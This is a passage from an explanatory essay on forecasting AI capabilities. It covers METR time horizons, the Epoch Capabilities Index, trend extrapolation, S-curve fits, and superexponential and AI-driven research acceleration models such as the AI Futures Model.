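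3. More capable systems usually do better on the tasks, but nobody knows how much extra capability each extra step on the measure represents.
4. A relationship known only to be increasing preserves the order of the models and says nothing about the sizes of the gaps.

If the argument holds, the charts can show which of two models is better but not how much better. Steps 1 and 4 are matters of definition, so the argument depends on steps 2 and 3. The case for step 3 differs from measure to measure.

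The meaning of a percentage point on a benchmark depends on how many easy and hard questions its writers chose to include. A model that learns one new skill may gain twenty points if many questions happen to need that skill.

ECI corrects for differences in difficulty, and Epoch AI calls the scale linear because, in theory, a ten-point rise is equally "impressive" wherever it starts. In the formula, ten more points multiply a model's odds on ARC-AGI (the expected score divided by the gap to a perfect score) by about eight, whether the model starts at 100 or at 140. This equal spacing depends on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, moved or stretched. A different curve could change the distances between models while fitting the scores about as well and leaving the ranking almost intact.

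A model's ECI also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore tend to raise those models' ECI without any change in the models. Benchmark writers also try to write tests that separate the newest models, so what the index measures changes as models improve. Ho and colleagues' index and METR's chart both turn upward in 2024, but critics suspect that part of this comes from new tests of multi-step reasoning, which arrived at about the same time as models trained to reason.

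Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a time horizon more than twice as long. If time horizons are treated as amounts of capability, that one update added more capability than the whole history of computing before it. Most people who use the chart prefer to count doublings, which avoids this odd result.

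In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one of METR's researchers gave a reason for counting doublings. A task one level more complex usually consists of several tasks from the level below (getting groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back), so the time a person needs is multiplied at each level. If that is right, exponential growth in time horizons corresponds to a steady rise in the level of complexity.

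Even doublings may not be equal steps. Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than those in the suite, and a new flat stretch would make the chart rise sharply even if the models changed little.

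The argument is a valid objection to reading "twice as capable" off a chart, but a weaker objection to narrower claims. For example, the claim that time horizons on METR's tasks double every few months is about minutes, so its truth doesn't depend on what capability in general turns out to be.

### Working time as a practical unit

Defenders of time horizons reply that an hour of skilled work means something outside the benchmark. Working time has a true zero, two hours are twice as long as one, and employers pay for labour by the hour. A manager can use a time horizon directly to decide how large a job to give an AI agent, but would need further information to use an ECI of 150.

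Doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't necessarily double its usefulness. A METR researcher guessed that on work much longer than the horizon, a doubling might speed people up by only about 1.2 times. They would have to step in half as often, but each time they would face about twice as much code, which they would understand less well and which would fail in more complicated ways.

The number of hours a task takes also depends on who does it, since METR's contractors took far longer than people who already knew the code. This changes the doubling time only if the ratio between the two groups' times varies with task length.

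### Forecasts of concrete thresholds

Another reply is that forecasters rarely need a unit of capability, because they want to know when something specific will happen. Suppose an AI system will be able to run a company's payroll without help once it reaches 170 on the imaginary index. At ten points a year, it gets there in year 7. The same threshold is 4,096 in the minutes column and 490 in the squared column, and converting the steady trend to either scale still gives year 7. In general, if g is any increasing function, x(t) reaches L exactly when g(x(t)) reaches g(L).

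Changing the scale leaves the forecast date the same only if the forecaster converts the curve as well as the threshold. A forecaster who had only the column of minutes and extended the last year's gain of 192 minutes in a straight line would forecast year 25. The same method applied to the squared column gives a date late in year 7. The choice of scale can easily change the forecast, though not when the event happens, because the forecaster has to decide on which scale the trend will stay straight. The main evidence for that choice is how well the curve has fitted so far.

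The forecaster also has to know where the threshold lies. A test with real accounts could show this for payroll, but for a threshold such as "a month of work", it depends on what that work consists of.

### A month of work made of small tasks

Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the idea of a time horizon holds up for work lasting weeks, because longer projects tend to be easier to divide into smaller tasks. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour and is almost impossible to divide, since each step depends on everything before it. A simple browser game takes about a day and can be divided with difficulty. A month-long software project divides quite well, and a project of several person-years should nearly always be divided. Cotra suggests that most big software projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. She thinks a mathematician's year-long struggle with one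 conjecture may be an exception.

In an extreme case, a 160-hour project consists of 160 separate one-hour pieces. If nobody can check the pieces and one bad piece ruins the whole project, a 50% chance of finishing requires 99.6% success on each piece. Under METR's formula with β = 1, that success rate corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 230 hours, which is longer than the project. If instead a test shows immediately whether each piece works, and each new attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, an agent with a one-hour horizon can finish in about 320 attempts.

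Real attempts are not independent, so the second figure is too optimistic. Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded or failed on every run of a task, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Retrying does not help an agent with pieces it always fails. Still, both projects would take a person a month, and the range from one hour to 230 hours between them is almost eight doublings, or more than two years at METR's latest rate.

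In this case, working time still measures the wages the company saves, but it no longer indicates how difficult the work is. The threshold reply works if the forecast names the project and states whether the agent can test its work as it goes. "The date when horizons reach one month" is a poor substitute, because an agent may finish a project that can be split into smaller tasks long before then.

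There is some evidence that agents can already do projects longer than their measured time horizon by dividing them into smaller tasks. Cotra notes that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), imperfectly but better than most people expected. Each project would take people weeks or months, while the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours. Both projects were unusually well specified. If all large projects could be divided as easily, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size.

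She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that never gets into the written plans. Splitting a six-month project into pieces clean enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. METR (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human tasks that last months require collaboration. Different reasonable choices of long tasks could therefore produce quite different trends. This is a reason to be cautious about the extrapolation by Ho and colleagues, who converted their capability trend into a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. Their interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks does not cover uncertainty about what counts as a 17-week task.

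One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. The one-hour bug would still take an hour, and the mathematician's conjecture might still take a year, but a project that divides perfectly would take only as long as its longest piece. The change would mostly affect the top of METR's chart. For example, if a team could finish a year-long software project in two months, the project would drop 2.6 doublings on the vertical axis, or about nine months of progress at the latest rate.

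## When extending a past trend is justified

Whatever unit goes on the vertical axis, the data stop at today's models, and a forecaster needs a reason to draw the line further. The reasoning behind most capability forecasts has four steps:

1. The measure has followed the same trend for years.
2. The causes of the trend will persist over the forecast period.
3. Nobody knows of anything that will break it.
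4. Continuation is therefore the best guess.

Whether extending a trend is justified depends on the length of the forecast. It may be safe to assume that the trend's causes will persist for one year but not for five, so the same reasoning can justify a forecast for 2027 but not one for 2032.

### The record of extended trends

The argument assumes that trends which have held tend to continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. For every possible past year, they forecast later costs using only the latest six years of data available at that point, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

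They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. In each step, the logarithm changes by a fixed amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The forecast for τ steps ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last m steps.

METR fits a straight line by regression, which treats each departure from the line as temporary. A random walk treats departures as permanent, so if a breakthrough puts a technology a year ahead of its trend, the technology stays a year ahead and keeps growing at the old rate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

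Such a forecast can miss because new shocks pile up after the forecaster makes it, and because the forecaster got the drift slightly wrong to begin with. If each shock has variance σ², then τ of them add up to a variance of τσ². The estimated drift is an average of m past steps, so its variance is σ²/m, and extending it over τ steps multiplies that by τ². Together they give

error variance ≈ σ²(τ + τ²/m)

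In short forecasts, shocks cause most of the error, and the typical error grows with the square root of the forecast horizon. When the horizon is longer than the period the data cover (τ > m), most of the error comes from the estimate of the drift, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

Suppose a forecaster has five yearly measurements, which give four steps (m = 4). The quantity has doubled once a year on average, and a typical yearly shock is half a doubling. Transistor costs in Farmer and Lafond's data had about this ratio of noise to drift.

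| Years ahead | Central forecast | Standard error, in doublings | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 0.56 | 0.9× to 4.3× |
| 2 | 4× | 0.87 | 1.2× to 13× |
| 4 | 16× | 1.41 | 2.3× to 114× |
| 8 | 256× | 2.45 | 8.6× to 7,600× |

The top of the range is less than five times the bottom for one year ahead, 50 times for four years ahead, and almost 900 times for eight years ahead.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the forecaster knows the size of a typical shock. Someone who has to estimate it from the same four steps needs a range of 3.2 standard errors on each side instead of two. Shocks are also correlated, so a good year is often followed by another. In Farmer and Lafond's data, this made squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Allowing for both in the example leaves the best guess at 16-fold growth but widens the four-year range to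 between a third of today's level and almost 800 times that level.

If the fluctuations in a trend are real changes rather than measurement error, measuring more often adds little information about the average growth rate. The average of the past steps equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the points in between cancel out. A year with twenty model releases adds more points than a year with four, but it still adds only one year to the record. METR's interval for its doubling time reflects measurement uncertainty, but not the chance that future growth will differ from past growth.

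The data on the 53 technologies support extrapolation. Errors grew roughly as the formula predicts as forecasts looked further ahead. Forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond used more years of history, up to the 16 they could test properly, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. Some trends changed suddenly, and the measured errors include the effects of those changes.

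However, the selection of technologies makes the method look more accurate than it should. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would stall. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to overestimate progress slightly. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, and none improved as fast as METR's time horizons have grown. The fastest, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while time horizons have grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2019.

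Extending a past trend is justified as a best guess if it is more accurate than the alternatives. One alternative is expert judgment, but expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Another is to extrapolate from cumulative production instead of calendar time, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

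### Which past trend to extend

It is harder to justify extending a trend because it has held for years when the record contains more than one trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends METR's chart at two different rates. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, the long-run rate, AI systems will be able to do a month of programming work (167 hours) by the end of 2029. If they double every four months, the rate since 2024, AI systems will reach that point by the end of 2027.

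Farmer and Lafond's results support using the longest available record, but only if the underlying rate has not changed. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI tested whether the rate had changed, using four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another index built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where t is time and the other letters are fitted parameters.

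| Curve | Formula | Progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Steady in each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | A line with at most one bend | Steady, with at most one change of speed |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up by a fixed amount each year |
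| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the last |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Developers train reasoning models to work through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Because the horizon here is the logarithm of task length, the single line represents exponential growth in task length, and the exponential curve represents superexponential growth.

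Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which resembles Farmer and Lafond's method of forecasting as if from a past date. It fitted each curve to the models available up to a cut-off date, used the curve to predict the results of later models, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. The first cut-off was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured the errors for the next model and over periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use the six-month period as the main test.

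It repeated all this on four versions of the data, one of which corrected for changes in the pace of releases. It also checked how easily each ranking changed by rerunning the comparison without single models or without blocks containing a tenth of the days. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on ECI, time horizons and mathematics had sped up, rather than following a single line from 2023 on. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several continuously accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

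WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single line fitted its data best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

The test is a limited guide to long forecasts. None of the eight candidates is an S-curve, so the comparison could show a slowdown only as a change of slope, either within the broken line or between the two separate lines. Six months is also too short to tell gradual curves apart. If the extra term in a quadratic adds one point to the forecast after six months, it adds 100 after five years, because it grows with the square of time.

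The winning curve also depends on hindsight. An analyst in 2026 can sort models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones, but nobody in early 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. Extending the earlier doubling time of 196 days for two years would have predicted 13-fold growth in time horizons. METR has measured a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which amounts to almost 300-fold growth over two years. The forecast would have been about 20 times too low, even though the trend had held for years when it was made.

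### Whether the causes will last

The trend's main causes are growth in computing power, in spending on it and in training data, along with better algorithms. A forecaster can check separately whether each is likely to continue. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's trend.

In their model, time horizons depend on effective compute, which rises with both computing power and better algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use computing power. Both time horizons and computing power grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which can happen in the model only if horizons rise as a fixed power of effective compute. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, horizons take twice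 as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic axes, horizons rose with compute in roughly straight lines, and a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families. The lines flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

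They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for more distant goals because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

There are several reasons to expect a slowdown of this kind:

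- Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to expand step by step, checking the returns before paying for the next step, and larger projects also take longer to complete.
- Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer training runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.
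- *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year, and expects slower growth after 2028 as well as a shortage of natural text.
- Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the unique text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, growing only 50% by 2030, although images, video and audio could perhaps triple the usable data.

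By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing power grows as fast as their spending, both companies are taking a rising share of the world's new chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

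Some forecasters expected the faster trend since 2024 to end sooner because it had a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, suggested that companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their training compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute this way can increase that amount a hundredfold before it needs more chips, but only once. The post predicted a return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 METR still measured a doubling time of 3.6 months at the 50% success rate, so the slowdown had not yet appeared in that measure.

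One model can also jump ahead for a reason that cannot be repeated. In spring 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, citing the fact that it cost about five times as much to use. Such an increase makes later progress arrive sooner without raising the long-run rate.

METR's review of Anthropic is the strongest evidence against tying capability so closely to computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.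 Whitfill and colleagues assumed there would be no such feedback, so their proportional rule probably no longer holds at Anthropic.

METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this view, which had changed several times during the review. It therefore looks reasonable to assume that nothing known will break the trend for about a year. This assumption is much weaker after 2028, when several known limits may start to slow progress. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend lines much beyond a time horizon of one month of work, partly because of these limits and partly because AI may speed up its own development.

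### S-curves

No physical quantity grows exponentially forever, and many critics conclude that the capability trend is the early part of an S-curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to show that the curve had already passed its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had found that an S-curve fitted to its earlier data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future.

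Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its line to logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon adds far more to the score than a 50% error on a three-minute one, so the score mostly depends on how closely a curve fits the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

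An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling would be at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, reached 4 hours 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling.

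They also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They proved that when several such curves are multiplied and their inflection points are spread out, the product can keep growing fast while each curve levels off, and it flattens only after the last inflection point. Their fit placed the inflection point for basic models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. This model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from AI models released in early 2026 did not refute it.

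Results since then do not look like a plateau. Starting from GPT-5, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 11 hours by November 2026 on METR's original suite and about 17 hours on Time Horizon 1.1. METR's latest estimates for the best public models reach 27 hours. These estimates come from a new set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but they are above the exponential that Ge and colleagues expected progress to fall below.

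Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why such forecasts go wrong. The standard S-curve, the logistic, follows the equation

growth per unit of time = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where y is the current level, k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is practically exponential. The early data therefore show k clearly and contain almost no information about L.

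Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of 212 days and a ceiling of 100 hours. When the horizon reaches 10 hours, growth has slowed to 90% of its initial rate and the doubling time is about 235 days. That is inside METR's interval of 171 to 249 days, so we could not use the chart to tell this curve from one with no ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the doubling time would be 214 days. Other S-curves are even harder to detect. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family that is exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point would not show where the ceiling is.

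Curve-fitting software still returns an inflection point, which tends to be close to the date of the analysis. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated inflection kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real inflection occurred. Forecasts of peak oil production have followed the same pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising. A study from July 2020 projected about 14 million COVID-19 infections in total worldwide, but at least ten times as many had occurred by September 2021.

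Scott Alexander's main argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, his May 2026 reply to Ge and colleagues on Astral Codex Ten, is that growth has to end eventually, but this gives no reason to expect it to end around the time someone happens to be analysing it. His examples include United Nations projections that kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and forecasts that kept expecting solar power installation to slow down. He chose these cases because the forecasters had been wrong, so they show that forecasting an S-curve too early is a common mistake, but not that most S-curve forecasts are premature. He also gives an example where growth did stop: the airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

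Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone who does not, he recommends Lindy's law, under which the median remaining life of a process equals its age so far. If a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

a / (a + s)

If the current AI scaling trend began in 2019, it is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least another seven is 50%.

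The answer depends heavily on the choice of trend. The faster growth in time horizons began in early 2024, so it was a little over two years old when Alexander was writing. The same formula gives it an almost 50% chance of ending within two years. Lindy's law also estimates only when a trend will change, not whether growth will then slow down or speed up, and the last change was a speed-up. It is a reasonable default for AI progress in general, but it gives much weaker support for extending the steepest recent trend.

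Ge and colleagues agree with the other side that continued exponential growth is plausible and that the data alone cannot rule it out. In their model, growth continues if another breakthrough comparable to reasoning arrives in time. They leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether one will.

### Tasks AI cannot do yet

If every model scores zero on a task, there is no growth rate to estimate, and an exponential curve cannot be fitted because zero has no logarithm. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extending a trend often works well for tasks AI already does with minimal competence, but he expects most of the future economic value to come from tasks it cannot do at all yet. He argues that forecasts by extrapolation are therefore systematically too low over long periods.

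His evidence is a series of forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of the AI of the day. Economists in 2013 expected computers to be limited to jobs that programmers could specify rule by rule, and deep learning removed that limit within a decade. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in the Harvard Business Review of what AI could and could not do. It did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important in 2025.

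Erdil applies the same criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23% of them would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Savings of about 15% on each raise productivity by roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this a fair estimate for slightly better language models, but objects that it keeps the 20% fixed for ten years while AI learns to do other things.

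For tasks with no trend, he suggests reasoning from what the human brain needs. The brain performs roughly 10^15 calculations per second, so a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10^24. AI companies already have that much computing power, and on most tasks they have as much training data as a person sees, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that doing so took fewer than 10^45 calculations.

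Erdil then assumes that the search for such an algorithm will succeed when total computation is somewhere between 10^30 and 10^45, with each tenfold increase equally likely to be enough. The lower end is roughly the most computation that could have been used so far. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 tenfold steps and gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

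The result assumes that every tenfold step is equally likely to succeed, and no past data support that assumption. The chance by 2030 would be far higher if most of the probability lay in the first few steps, and close to zero if it lay near the evolutionary limit. Farmer and Lafond could check their method against thousands of past forecasts, but few estimates like Erdil's exist to check. His objection applies mainly to forecasts of what AI will do across the whole economy in ten years. It is much weaker against a forecast of METR's time horizon for next year, because the best models already complete many of the tasks that forecast depends on.

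## Forecasts in which growth speeds up

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the last, so it curves upward even on a logarithmic axis. Forecasters give two main reasons to expect this from AI. Longer tasks may stop being harder for AI beyond some length, and AI may speed up the research that produces better AI.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In the simplest case, the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings last d, 0.9d, 0.81d and so on, and the first n of them together take

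d · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10d · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 10d(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10d months without reaching it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 10d months. If each doubling is shorter by a fraction s instead of a tenth, the limit is d/s months.

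The table starts from METR's November 2026 figures, a 27-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, which give a limit of 36 months.

| Doublings | Time horizon (working time) | Months needed, constant doubling time | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 months | 18 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 14 years | 36 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 14,000 years | 72 | 31.6 |
| 50 | 15 trillion years | 180 | 35.8 |

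The last rows are absurd because the formula allows about 15 hours for the 50th doubling and under five minutes for the 100th, while developers need weeks or months to train, test and release a new system. They also have no 14,000-year tasks to test such a system on. So the 10% rule has to fail before month 36, but the formula doesn't show when. The curve is still usable for nearby thresholds. It reaches five months of work only about three months earlier than the plain exponential does.

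An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI system's success rate never drops below 50%, however long the task. This would not mean infinite capability, because a system that succeeded on 55% of tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon and still fail 45% of one-minute tasks.

Superexponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose successive doublings take d, d/2, d/3, d/4 and so on. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time still grows without limit. The first 50 doublings take about 4.5d, and the first 1,000 take about 7.5d. An upward bend in the data therefore doesn't by itself show that the curve will reach infinity at a finite date.

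### The argument from very long tasks

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects time horizons to grow superexponentially. If the doubling time were constant, an AI system that could do ten-year tasks would need more than three further doublings before it could do hundred-year tasks, and each would take as long as the doubling from one hour to two. Kokotajlo finds that hard to believe, because a system that can finish a ten-year project must already be able to plan, notice and recover from its own mistakes, and learn what it lacks. It is difficult to name a further skill that only a twenty-year project would demand. If there is none, each doubling should need less progress than the last.

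METR's formula for the odds of success, (h/t)^β, shows how this could look in the data if β, the steepness of the curve, falls. A system that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks has odds of 4 to 1, so its horizon is 4^(1/β) hours. That is 4 hours if β is 1, about 11 hours if β is 0.58 (the value for Claude Opus 4.5), about 100 hours if β is 0.3 and about a million hours if β is 0.1. The horizon grows even though the system gets no better at one-hour tasks, because its odds of success fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

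One weakness of the argument is that it doesn't establish when the doublings start to get shorter. It concerns ten-year tasks, which are more than nine doublings beyond a 27-hour horizon. If doublings get easier only after the horizon reaches one working year, the six doublings before that still take 3.6 months each, or nearly two years in total.

Doublings could also get harder for a while. A company can give an AI system thousands of one-hour practice tasks in a day and check the answers by computer. It can't do this with year-long projects, which also require abilities that short tasks barely test, such as keeping track of decisions made months earlier. If Cotra is right that big projects usually break into smaller ones, "a ten-year task" may not refer to a definite level of difficulty.

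The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in 2025 gave substantial weight to the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, the blogger titotal published the most detailed critique of that model, objecting among other things that the starting point hardly matters on such a curve. The objection is correct. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, a system with a 27-hour horizon reaches one month of work in about 9 months, and a system with a one-second horizon reaches it in about 31. The second system starts with a horizon almost 100,000 times shorter but arrives less than two years later. On a plain exponential, it would arrive five years later.

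Another objection was that the curve fits the past badly, and newer data can test this. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, and the best public models reached 27 hours about three years later, an increase of 8.8 doublings. If the latest doubling took 3.6 months and each doubling was 10% shorter than the one before, the increase would have taken just over four years. If every doubling had taken 3.6 months, it would have taken two years and eight months. Shortening each doubling by about 3% matches the actual total of about three years.

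This check is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. But it shows that the forecast depends heavily on a number that the data barely constrain. With a 3% reduction, the limit is about ten years away instead of three.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced that model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a single model that runs from today's systems to full automation of coding and on to superintelligence, which they define as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It works in a loop:

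1. **Effective compute.** The model multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the software. If a developer uses four times as much computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute rises eightfold.
2. **Coding time horizon.** Effective compute determines how long a coding task AI can do. The model can make each doubling of the horizon need less additional effective compute than the last, which is how Kokotajlo's argument enters.
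3. **Automation of coding.** AI does a growing share of the coding at an AI company, until it can do all of it. The forecasters have to guess the horizon at which that happens.
4. **Experiments.** Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
5. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting them, so it sets how much the company learns from each one. AI's research taste also improves with effective compute.
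6. **Feedback.** More experiments and better taste make software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

Step 4 limits the feedback, because a company with unlimited programmers would still be short of chips. A simple formula for this kind of bottleneck is

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/L)

where L is the factor by which coding labour grows and w is the part of the work that extra coding labour cannot speed up. Unlimited labour gives a speed-up of 1/w. The forecasters' 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from about 2 times to about 200 times. In this formula, the low end makes tenfold coding labour worth a speed-up of 1.8, and the high end makes it worth 9.6.

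What happens after full automation depends on a contest between more researchers and harder problems. A standard economic model of research is

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β (unrelated to METR's β) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers as its software becomes more efficient. If E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is k · A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger. If λ exceeds β by 0.15, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, exactly as in the simplest case above.

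Forecasters call the accelerating case a software-only singularity because it needs no new hardware. It is less likely if experiments need a lot of computing power. For example, if E grows only with the square root of A, λ must be more than twice β for growth to accelerate.

Critics of the model have concentrated on its inputs. Its date for full automation of coding depends heavily on how strongly time horizons are assumed to accelerate, and measurements of those horizons have wide error bars. Estimates of how much coding AI already does may also be misleading. AI wrote much of Anthropic's code by late 2025, but when code is easy to produce, people produce a lot that would never have been worth a programmer's time. The model may also leave out a source of growth. It ties research taste to effective compute, but researchers who run more experiments probably develop better judgement too.

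The December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did. The AI Futures Project said a significant reason was that it now expected smaller speed-ups from AI before full automation. METR's findings at Anthropic later challenged that assumption.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

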